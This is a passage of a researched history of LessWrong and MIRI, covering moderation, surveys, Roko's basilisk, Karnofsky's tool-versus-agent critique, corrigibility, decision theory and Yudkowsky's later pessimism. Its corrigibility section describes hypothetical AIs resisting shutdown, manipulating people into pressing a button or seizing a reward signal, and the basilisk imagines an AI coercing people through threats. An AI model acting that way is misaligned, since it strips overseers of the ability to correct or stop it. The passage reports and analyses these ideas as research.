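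An invented example shows why one person can do so much damage. Ten regulars each write one good comment a day and a newcomer writes two bad ones, so 10 out of 12 comments, or 83%, are good. One regular wants at least 85% and leaves, which lowers the figure to 9 out of 11, or 82%. A second regular would have accepted 83% but finds 82% too low. When she leaves, the figure drops to 80%, even though the newcomer still writes the same two bad comments a day.

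Yudkowsky thought moderators hesitate to delete comments because they confuse deletion with censorship. He thought academics in particular forget that universities already keep most people out by charging a great deal to enter. He also attributed the hesitation to an old human instinct to stop anyone from becoming chief. On LessWrong, members would do most of the moderating through their votes. He told them that if they wanted to downvote a comment but worried that they merely disagreed with it, the comment was bad at least nine times out of ten.

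That figure was a guess, and an odd one from Yudkowsky, since *The Bottom Line* had warned that people find good reasons for conclusions they have already reached. A LessWrong commenter who had grown up in a different period of the internet replied that the communities he knew had instead died because members downvoted people for disagreeing with them and moderators protected their friends. Both kinds of decline can happen on the same site, and LessWrong later had to deal with the kind he described.

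### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

LessWrong's most successful advertisement was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015 and used to point readers to the site. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, so Harry arrives at the school of magic knowing about experiments and cognitive biases.

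On the train, Harry sets Hermione a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule. She may propose other sets of three, and he will tell her whether they fit. Most people suspect something like "even numbers going up by two", try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" each time, and announce the wrong rule, as Hermione does. The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. They could have discovered this by trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks the rule they guessed. The scene uses a story to teach a lesson from the Sequences, which is to ask what a belief rules out.

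In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through the novel. In 2023, long after Yudkowsky finished it, the novel was still the most common route to the site, named by 28% of those who answered and by 22% of those who had joined in the previous five years.

Readers also started meeting in person. Of the 546 people who answered a 2023 survey question about LessWrong meetups, 40% had been to one, though only 14% went regularly. About one in six respondents had dated somebody they met through the community. Most had never visited its centre in Berkeley, California, where members shared houses and often employers.

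The plan to supply other causes with people worked best for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, a large share for one website, though some of them would no doubt have joined anyway. By 2020 the share had fallen to 8%, because the movement had found many other ways to recruit.

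### Roko's basilisk

The best-known event in the site's history began on 23 July 2010, when a member named Roko Mijic posted an argument that became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with its stare. It goes roughly like this:

1. A future superintelligence that wanted the best for humanity would want people to have built it sooner, because every delay costs lives.
2. People alive today would work harder to build it if they expected it to punish those who knew about it and failed to help.
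3. The AI cannot act on the past, but people can try to predict what it will do. If they predict the punishment, the threat works before the AI exists.
4. The AI might therefore carry out the threat by torturing simulations of the people who had not helped.

The AI could threaten people this way only if they had heard the argument, so reading the post supposedly put them in danger. Rob Bensinger later said that Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build such an AI.

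Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and rejected the argument. He said that a friendly AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone once it existed, because it would already have been created. This reply is weaker than it looks because it resembles the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the money is also already in place, and Yudkowsky favoured taking one box. An AI might benefit from being the kind that carries out its threats.

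His other, stronger reply is that the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the player very well, whereas nobody today knows a future AI well enough to tell whether it would punish them. The AI's behaviour therefore cannot influence people today in the way the argument needs. Threats also work only against people who give in, so someone who firmly ignores them gives the AI no reason to make any. Other members pointed out that it is just as easy to imagine a second AI that punishes everyone who helped the first. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since it gives no way to choose which of many possible gods to obey.

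Yudkowsky nevertheless deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. Roko had mentioned that someone had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky did not want more people to suffer. He also worried that some other version of the argument might work.

The ban made the idea famous. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and in 2018 a pun on it brought Elon Musk and the singer Grimes together. Gwern, a prominent member, wrote that only a few people on the site took it very seriously. One person who brooded on it was Ziz LaSota, founder of the Zizians, a fringe offshoot later linked to several killings.

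Deleting the post was defensible, but banning discussion of it was a mistake. Members could no longer explain on the site why the argument fails, and the silence looked like fear to outsiders. The ban also raised a problem that Yudkowsky's essay on gardens did not cover. Many people will look for a comment that a moderator has removed as dangerous, whereas nobody looks for one removed because it was dull.

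### What the surveys show

Much of what is known about LessWrong's members comes from a community survey. *The LessWrong Community Census* recounts that Scott Alexander started it and others later took it over. In the 2023 round, 558 people answered over 32 days. Their median age was 29, half lived in the United States, and more than half worked or studied in computing. Three-quarters were cisgender men, so the site still had the shortage of women for which Yudkowsky had suggested nine possible causes in 2009.

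As their political label, 32% of respondents chose liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democrat and 2% conservative. About 78% were atheists, and 64% leaned toward consequentialism, the view that an act's results decide whether it is right. Half of the 425 people who gave a date expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030. The next survey, in late 2024, had 279 respondents and a similar mix, though the share of conservatives rose to 5%.

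These readers did not accept everything Yudkowsky taught. About 38% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which present the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as obviously right. But respondents gave the interpretation an average probability of 50%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

The survey figures describe only the people who chose to answer. The *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) invited anyone who identified as a "LessWronger", including people who hardly read the site, and 43% of respondents had never posted or commented there. Alexander had already noted in *2011 Survey Results* that, of 1,090 respondents, 165 had no karma and 406 had skipped the question, which left only 519 who he could show had posted on LessWrong. The average reported IQ in 2023 was 135, but only 137 of the 558 respondents gave a score, and people with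 high scores are probably keener to report them.

### Why the writers left

Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. Around the same time, according to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky began spending most of his time on fan fiction. Other regulars also moved to their own blogs, where they could choose their subjects and set the rules for comments. LessWrong depended on a few people willing to write long essays without pay, and it offered them little that a blog did not.

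The number of people who answered each community's survey shows where the readers went.

| Year | LessWrong | Slate Star Codex, later Astral Codex Ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 649 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | none listed |
| 2017 | about 300 | 5,500 |
| 2020 | 61 | 8,043 |
| 2022 | 186 | 7,341 |
| 2024 | 279 | 5,982 |

The table exaggerates the change. Alexander's subscribers get his survey by email, while the response to LessWrong's depends on how hard a volunteer promotes it, and the site certainly did not shrink fiftyfold between 2016 and 2020. But the gap is too wide for publicity to explain all of it, and it has lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents.

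Voting also caused trouble. In 2014 a moderator banned a member for downvoting everything that certain opponents wrote, but the member kept coming back under new names. A commenter in *on pruning an overgrown garden* feared that every community is "one dedicated attack away from ruin", and recalled that it was hard to add new tools to the old code.

Slate Star Codex became the main meeting place of the rationalist community and drew many readers from outside it. Alexander wrote long reviews of medical and social research, often beginning with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure he was. In March 2020 he reviewed the studies on face masks and concluded that masks probably helped against Covid, contrary to official American advice at the time. That June he took the blog down because a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name, which he had kept off the blog for privacy and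 safety. Within days, more than six thousand people, including Pinker, signed a petition supporting him. He returned in January 2021 with a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and published his name himself. The newspaper ran its article three weeks later.

### Neoreaction

In its early years LessWrong also attracted some followers of neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and equality and whose best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin. One participant founded the blog More Right. In a 2019 article in the journal Third Text, Ana Teixeira Pinto treated that blog and Roko's basilisk as signs of a new form of fascist ideology.

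Yudkowsky has strongly rejected neoreaction, and Alexander wrote a long rebuttal of it in 2013. In the 2016 survey, 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9%) called themselves neoreactionaries, which is good evidence against describing the membership as neoreactionary. It is weaker evidence about influence, since a few prolific writers can affect a forum more than their numbers suggest, and people may share some of a movement's ideas without accepting its name. The survey therefore does not rule out the criticism that LessWrong gave neoreactionary writers an early audience.

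### The rebuilding of 2017 and 2018

A small team led by Oliver Habryka wrote new software for the site. They opened a test version in 2017 and replaced the old site in 2018. Several of their changes dealt with the problems that had driven people away.

- Votes now carry different weights. A member can cast an ordinary vote or a strong one, and the strong vote counts for more the more karma the voter has. With a new account it is worth a point or two, and with a long and popular record it can be worth ten. A troublemaker with a dozen new accounts therefore has little power.
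- Authors can ban particular people from commenting on their posts, which gives them some of the control they would have on their own blogs.
- Since 2022 readers have been able to vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. This is a direct answer to the complaint that people downvote whatever they disagree with, although nothing forces voters to keep the two apart.

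Weighted voting also tends to reinforce the site's existing opinions, because people earn karma by writing what established members like, which gives them more say over what newcomers see.

The team added a yearly review to correct another weakness of karma, which records how readers felt on the day they read something. Members now review posts at least a year old and vote on the best. The first review covered more than 2,000 posts from 2018 and used quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same post takes more points than the last, so voters who strongly favor one post have less influence over the others. If the first vote takes one point, the second two and so on, ten votes for one post use 55 points, enough for a single vote on each of 55 posts. The team published the winners in book form.

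In 2018 they opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research where only approved members can post directly. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss them.

The rebuilt site attracted new people. Of the 525 respondents who said in 2023 how long they had been in the community, 290 had found it within the previous five years.

### From rationality to AI

Some of those newcomers came for AI, which the site once asked its members not to mention and now covers more than any other subject. In 2023 the survey's organiser, at the site team's request, asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over the previous three years. On a scale from 1 to 10, the 452 people who answered gave an average of 6.7, and 74% chose 6 or higher. The survey did not reach people who had left because they disliked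 the change, so former readers' opinion of it is probably less favourable. Respondents often named "AI content" as the best or the worst thing about the site, and several asked for a button to hide it.

The change fits Yudkowsky's original purpose in teaching rationality, but it fits less well with his proposal for a common ground that many causes could share without any of them crowding out the others.

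AI also changed the moderators' work. A language model can write a plausible essay in seconds, and somebody then has to spend several minutes finding out whether it is worth anything. In March 2025 the moderators set rules for text written with AI. Authors had to add substantial work of their own and could not include claims they had not checked or did not understand. The rough guide was to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. Moderators cannot see how long anyone spent, so they have to judge by the result.

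### Lighthaven and the FTX money

In late 2022, Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong, began acquiring the former Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley. It turned the inn into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and other gatherings.

Some of the money came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, which collapsed in November 2022. In June 2024 The Guardian reported that FTX's bankruptcy administrators wanted back about $5 million in grants to Lightcone, including funds that had gone toward the campus. Administrators can often reclaim gifts that a company made shortly before it collapsed and share them among its creditors, even if the recipients did nothing wrong. Lightcone could therefore have to repay money it had already spent on the campus.

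### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Lightcone opened Lightcone Commons, a website on which wealthy donors can decide together what to fund. It grew out of tools that Lightcone and others had built for earlier grant programmes, which distributed more than $100 million. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expected many new donors, including people who could sell shares once Anthropic and OpenAI went public. He thought that without help they would mostly choose safe and familiar charities, fall for confident frauds, or take years to give the money away.

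The site is meant to solve a timing problem among donors. Investors want to get into a promising company early because early money buys a larger share, while donors would rather be the last to fund a promising charity. If somebody else pays for it, they can spend their own money on something only they care about. If everyone waits, a project they all value may get nothing.

Donors on Lightcone Commons, or evaluators they trust, state how much they value the first dollars given to each project, the next dollars, and so on. The donors then take turns funding whatever they value most. When two donors want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, the first pays $300,000 towards a $400,000 project and the second pays $100,000. Donors can see where their money would go before they commit any.

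A donor could still cheat by hiding an interest in a popular project so that the others pay for all of it. Habryka admits that the method isn't perfect. Zvi thinks that anyone who games it will do so visibly, which would limit the damage among people who expect to deal with each other again. The method may work less well among strangers.

Lightcone takes 3% of the grants and the evaluators share 2%. Zvi, himself an evaluator, reported that organisers expected to give out about $20 million in the first round, which would bring Lightcone about $600,000 and the evaluators about $400,000. Each evaluator earns more the more money donors put behind their recommendations, which rewards persuasiveness as well as good judgment. Zvi worried that, in ordinary life, people might stop speaking frankly to someone who could direct millions of dollars to them. He had not seen this happen in four rounds of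 an older programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but planned to watch for it. He had also found that fund's latest round badly overloaded, with each evaluator given more than 200 applications to consider in a nominal 30 hours, or less than nine minutes per application. Evaluators on the new site can ignore anything outside their field.

Lightcone has since decided the first round's grants, and planned to finish a second in January 2027.

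## 2011 to 2022: outside criticism, mathematical research and loss of hope at the Institute

People kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommended programmes against poverty and disease, what it thought of the Institute. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, was fascinated by the risks from AI. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he called them enormous and regretted that so many people laughed them off, but he did not think the Institute was a strong choice for donors. The following February, Karnofsky (2011) interviewed some of the Institute's staff and asked for a list of everything it was doing. The first item was a plan for a panel of experts to review the research on subjects like diet.

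In May 2012 he published a long review on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*.

### Karnofsky's objections to the argument

Karnofsky began by supposing that the Institute had built a superintelligence with a goal it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the reasoning. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The designers might have made a mistake in the proof, proved the wrong thing, or given the machine a flawed picture of the world, and the Institute itself said a small error could be fatal. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove systems secure, and they still discover that a proof was wrong or defined "secure" badly. Karnofsky thought complicated plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them as they go.

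He then asked why a superintelligence needed goals at all. Google Maps scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide, so it has no reason to trick anybody. Karnofsky called such software a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can nearly always include the calculation and leave out the action. He thought a superintelligent tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and that people could use one to test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent. Karnofsky complained that the Institute simply assumed AI would be an agent. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, for instance, had made goals part of the definition of AI.

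He also doubted that the future would look much like the Institute's scenario. Specialised programs were overtaking people in one field after another, and might transform the world before anyone built a general AI. Some of the Institute's work reminded him of "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Making a program competent might also make it Friendly, since programmers could judge the intelligence of an assistant like Siri only by how helpful it was. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

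### His doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky did not think the Institute had shown that it was suited to such an ambitious task. It had published a great deal without clearly answering his objections, and few impressive people had endorsed its views. Thiel and Kurzweil, its best-known supporters, seemed to disagree with them. The staff spent most of their time on essays and rationality training instead of the theory they considered urgent. The 2009 theft had cost the Institute 22% of that year's budget, which he considered a major failure for such a small organisation.

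He was most critical of its belief in its own rationality. Staff and supporters seemed to think they reasoned better than other people, and to blame their lack of support on everyone else's poor reasoning. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with little in them. But he thought they didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as good essays on basketball wouldn't prove that their writer could play. As evidence, he wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. This is a crude test, because achievement also depends on luck and money, but Yudkowsky had told his readers that rationalists should win.

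Some supporters told Karnofsky that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He regarded this as a form of Pascal's mugging. In a 2011 post for GiveWell he had argued that people should discount an estimate more heavily the less reliable it is, and he illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose the good that donations do follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody claims that one donation will do *X* units of good, and the typical error in such a claim is as large as *X* itself. Bayes' theorem then gives an adjusted estimate of

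*X* / (1 + *X*²)

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so beyond a certain point, a vague claim is worth less the larger it is.

This result assumes that benefits follow a bell curve, which makes enormous benefits almost impossible before considering any evidence. Some charitable projects may have done thousands of times as much good as the average, and allowing for that would mean discounting large claims less severely. But Yudkowsky also rejected the argument from tiny probabilities, so the practical question was whether the Institute had a reasonable chance of helping, and Karnofsky thought it did not. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to set their money aside for later, partly to give the Institute a reason to improve.

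### The replies

Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, read a draft and largely agreed. He said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never explained clearly. In the comments on his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he wrote that he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books. Another commenter from the Institute said the board had expected to suffer for reporting the theft, but reported it partly because embezzlers often go from charity to charity while their embarrassed victims keep quiet. Muehlhauser defended the years of essays and conferences as preparation. He said the Institute had to find a few million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about the problem before it could have a research team.

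Yudkowsky (2012) replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a tool sounds simple only because people describe it in English. A program looking for a cure could not examine every possible action, though Karnofsky had assumed in his outline that it could. It would have to invent promising ones, and the result would depend on how it searched as well as what it was searching for. Yudkowsky argued that explaining the result would also be hard. The full explanation of why a chess computer recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted.

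Yudkowsky gave an example, borrowed from a commenter, of how trying to make the tool's explanations accurate and easy to follow might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The tool tells him, with 99.999% reliability, that he will soon die of it. He kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. The example works only if the tool chooses its words for their effect, and Karnofsky wanted a tool that displayed its results by a fixed procedure. But a fixed procedure might produce nothing a person could understand, so the difficulty remains.

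Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. A car's software adjusts the fuel mixture without the driver's input, because getting it would take time and the driver would have nothing useful to add. He concluded that the world needed specialists in such questions whether it built tools or agents. He questioned the 90% chance of disaster, asking how Karnofsky could know that so many capable people would miss something. He wrote that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so.

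### How tools became agents

Karnofsky soon became less sure of his argument. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published there, he said that advances in machine learning had made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. He had also expected that people would be able to see how a program reached its conclusions, but the same advances had made this look very hard.

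For several years, however, language models looked much like the tools he had described. They answered a question, then did nothing until somebody asked another. In 2023 a contributor to the discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides "fairly wrong", because AI had become more general than the supporters of tools expected but was still "extremely non-agentic".

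That description is now out of date. A developer can turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop where the model proposes an action, another program carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. Today's leading models can write and run code, use websites and finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Karnofsky was right that choosing an action and executing it are separate steps, and that AI could be very useful without executing actions. Tools also gave researchers something to experiment on, which the Institute had not expected. But because the steps are separate, anyone who has a capable tool can easily add the ability to act, and companies had strong reasons to do so. Yudkowsky had pointed out that requiring a person to approve every action slows the work down. Muehlhauser had added that even if six teams were careful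 enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

Karnofsky answered this in his 2012 review. He wrote that someone reckless enough to release an agent to win a race would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. That is close to what MIRI now believes. In July 2025 Karnofsky told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that too many AI developers did not want to slow down.

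### The change to mathematics

Muehlhauser reorganised the Institute within a year of the review. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Singularity University had bought the Summit, and the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two. MIRI (2013) explained that the researchers it had asked about possible names disliked the idea of working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or partisan. CFAR took over the rationality training, which left research as MIRI's only major activity.

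In its strategy statement, MIRI (2013) gave mainly practical reasons for choosing mathematics. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could now do the public outreach, with more prestige than MIRI. Few people could do good work on the strategic questions, but a mathematician could take up a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. These are reasons to expect progress, but they have little bearing on whether that progress would make AI safer. MIRI hoped that the more important philosophical problems would gradually become mathematical ones.

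Workshops were a cheap way to begin, at about $5,000 each. According to MIRI (2013), the first lasted eight days in November 2012 and brought together Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimates that MIRI published about as much research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all previous years combined.

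### An agent inside its own world

The standard theory of rational agents treats an agent rather like someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can damage the player's brain. The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

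Yudkowsky complained that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head, because it assumes its thinking happens outside the world. Karnofsky suggested using AIXI as a tool by printing its plan and adjusting its goal until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can have goals only about its own observations, such as a reward signal, and so would try to seize the reward button. Nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world while letting it discover what that world was made of.

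In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI grouped such problems under the name "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is too small to hold a complete picture of that world. It also has trouble reasoning about what would happen if it acted differently, because it may be able to predict what it will do.

Suppose an agent that knows its own code can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof of what it would get in each case. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. An agent that found a proof of that statement would take the $5, which would make the statement true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that some agents of this kind would find such a proof.

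The same theorem causes trouble for an AI that improves itself. The AI would try to prove that its new version will do only good things. The new version will act when it has proved that an action is good, so the old version has to show that whatever the new one proves is true. But a consistent mathematical system cannot show in general that everything it proves is true. It can show this only for weaker systems, so each generation of the AI would have to reason with a weaker system than the one before.

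Participants at the first workshop made progress on a related limit. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own notion of truth. Christiano and his colleagues proved that a system can still assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin. Their proof shows that such an assignment exists but gives no way to compute it.

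### Corrigibility

MIRI also wanted an AI that, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, would let people correct it or switch it off. MIRI called this property corrigibility. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares and three co-authors, examined it in a simple case with a shutdown button.

If a robot assigns a value of 10 to continuing its work and 4 to shutting down when someone presses a button, it would give up as much as 6 to keep people away from the button. If the programmers raise the value of shutting down to 15, the robot gains by pressing the button itself or frightening somebody into pressing it. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed giving the robot a bonus for shutting down equal to the difference, 6 with the original values, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a button press.

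The robot would then leave the button alone, but it would have no reason to keep it working. It would leave a broken wire unrepaired if the repair took any effort, and it might build helpers that ignored the button. The paper presented no design that met all its requirements and left the problem open.

Researchers at Berkeley tried another approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot is unsure what its owner wants, so it treats her decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad and lets her. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2001. In a paper for MIRI, Ryan Carey replied that a robot with a mistaken model of its owner might still ignore her. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved that agents meeting a few ordinary-looking conditions will usually try either to get their shutdown button pressed or to prevent it from being pressed. The problem was therefore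 real, and academics outside MIRI now work on it.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky had long wanted a decision theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but doesn't recommend chewing gum just because people with a protective gene tend to chew it. He and Soares proposed one in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

They treat a decision as the result of a calculation that may happen in more than one place. Two calculators that multiply 7 by 8 will show the same number, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor who reliably foresees your choice must in some way have worked through the same reasoning as you. The question is then which result of that reasoning would be best wherever it occurs. If you conclude that you should take one box, the predictor will have reached the same conclusion, and the box will contain $1,000,000. The gene does not work through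 your reasoning, so no conclusion you reach about gum can affect whether you have it.

The philosopher William MacAskill published a counterexample to functional decision theory in 2019. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. According to functional decision theory, you should still take the left-hand box. The theory's defenders reply that people who would do so almost never find a bomb there, and so nearly always save $100. That is a good reason to want to be such a person beforehand, but it gives you little reason to take the box once you can see the bomb. The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, where only money is at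 stake.

Applying the theory also requires working out what would follow if a calculation had a different result, which is like asking what else would be true if 7 times 8 were 54. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general answer. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, thought it needed major revision, and the editors rejected it. A narrower defence of the theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

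### Logical induction

MIRI's most admired result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every logical conclusion from what it knows. Under that assumption, the probability that some distant digit of π is a 7 must be 0 or 1, even if nobody has calculated the digit and a sensible person would say 10%.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues treated such probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is proved and nothing if it is disproved, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The traders are computer programs that look for mispriced shares. A separate program slowly proves statements, which settles the bets.

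Suppose the market kept charging 15 cents for "this digit is a 7". A trader could sell one share for each of a thousand digits, collect $150, and pay out about $100. It could repeat this forever and make unlimited profits. Under the paper's requirement, no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, so the price must eventually fall to 10 cents.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement. Each day it simulates more traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which their combined trades cannot make money. A theorem from topology guarantees that such prices exist. The probabilities converge over time and become consistent with one another. They also reflect many patterns long before anyone proves them. In most cases the algorithm comes to treat its own future probabilities as reliable, which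 partly solves the problem of self-trust.

These guarantees apply only in the long run, so the prices could be absurd for the first trillion days. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It gives an agent a way to form beliefs but not to choose actions, so the choice between the $5 and $10 notes remains a problem.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict and its money

Karnofsky had once taken the lack of expert support for MIRI as a sign that experts knew of strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the danger from AI, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Karnofsky was then very surprised when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made much the same case as MIRI and was received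 respectfully. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he announced that he now took the danger seriously, although he had not been convinced by MIRI's mathematics.

Open Philanthropy examined that work in 2016. Between them, four advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results chosen by MIRI, including an early version of logical induction. Open Philanthropy reported that most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and that the total was about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Deep learning produced today's powerful systems within ten years of the review.

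MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they did not have time for enough discussion. If so, a good review could be much stronger evidence than a bad one. For example, if reviewers are unimpressed by 90% of valuable work and 99% of worthless work, a bad review barely changes the odds that the work is valuable, while a good one multiplies them by ten. In 2017 a highly regarded machine-learning researcher gave logical induction a very positive review, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives this as a main reason for a much larger grant. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions.

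| Year | Grant to MIRI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years |

Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant partly to recognize MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem. It also valued having some researchers who expected standard methods to fail, though it thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject. It had originally wanted to provide no more than half of MIRI's funding, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). By 2020 its grants covered about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for the next two years (MIRI, 2020). In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, so MIRI was richer than ever when its leaders began to lose hope.

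### Private research and the loss of hope

Soares, who had become executive director in 2015, announced in November 2018 that MIRI would keep its results private by default and publish one only after deciding it was worthwhile. MIRI had begun new research in 2017 that involved more programming, and Soares thought ideas for making AI easier to understand might also help people build dangerous AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to think freely without first judging whether each idea was safe to share.

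Secrecy is a reasonable precaution if the ideas are powerful, but it prevents outsiders from finding out whether they are. It also removed the kind of outside check that Karnofsky had asked for in 2012. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it would later need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for MIRI's research, but it made its largest grant to MIRI while the main research was secret. It saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee.

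In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research that had most excited its leaders, who were looking for more promising approaches. It had also considered leaving Berkeley, but according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* it decided to stay. By then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, the wider field had well-funded safety teams that all reported slow but encouraging progress, but Yudkowsky told them that their solutions would fail.

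On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He meant most of it, though the date allowed readers to treat it as a joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, but that people should still try to improve its chances so that it would at least fail with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Doubling the odds earns one point, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. This gave people a reason to keep working when success seemed very unlikely. He warned them not to do anything unethical out of desperation, because such schemes usually make matters worse.

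He set out his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that researchers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods that keep it safe then may fail once it is strong enough to do so. Training a system to behave well does not ensure that it has the goals its trainers intended. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having children, but humans invented contraception. People also cannot check a plan they are not clever enough to understand, which had been part of his case against tool AI in 2012.

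Yudkowsky had come close to agreeing with Karnofsky's first objection, that nobody should expect an untested theory to work the first time. In 2012 he had said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses. He still thought the problem was solvable under those conditions, but he no longer expected humanity to have them.

Christiano, who by then ran his own alignment organisation, replied that he agreed with much of the list but thought Yudkowsky was far too confident. He expected AI to improve gradually enough for researchers to study many of the problems in weaker systems, and thought those systems could help with the research before anyone built one that could take over.

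## 2012 to 2026: the Center for Applied Rationality and what its workshops teach

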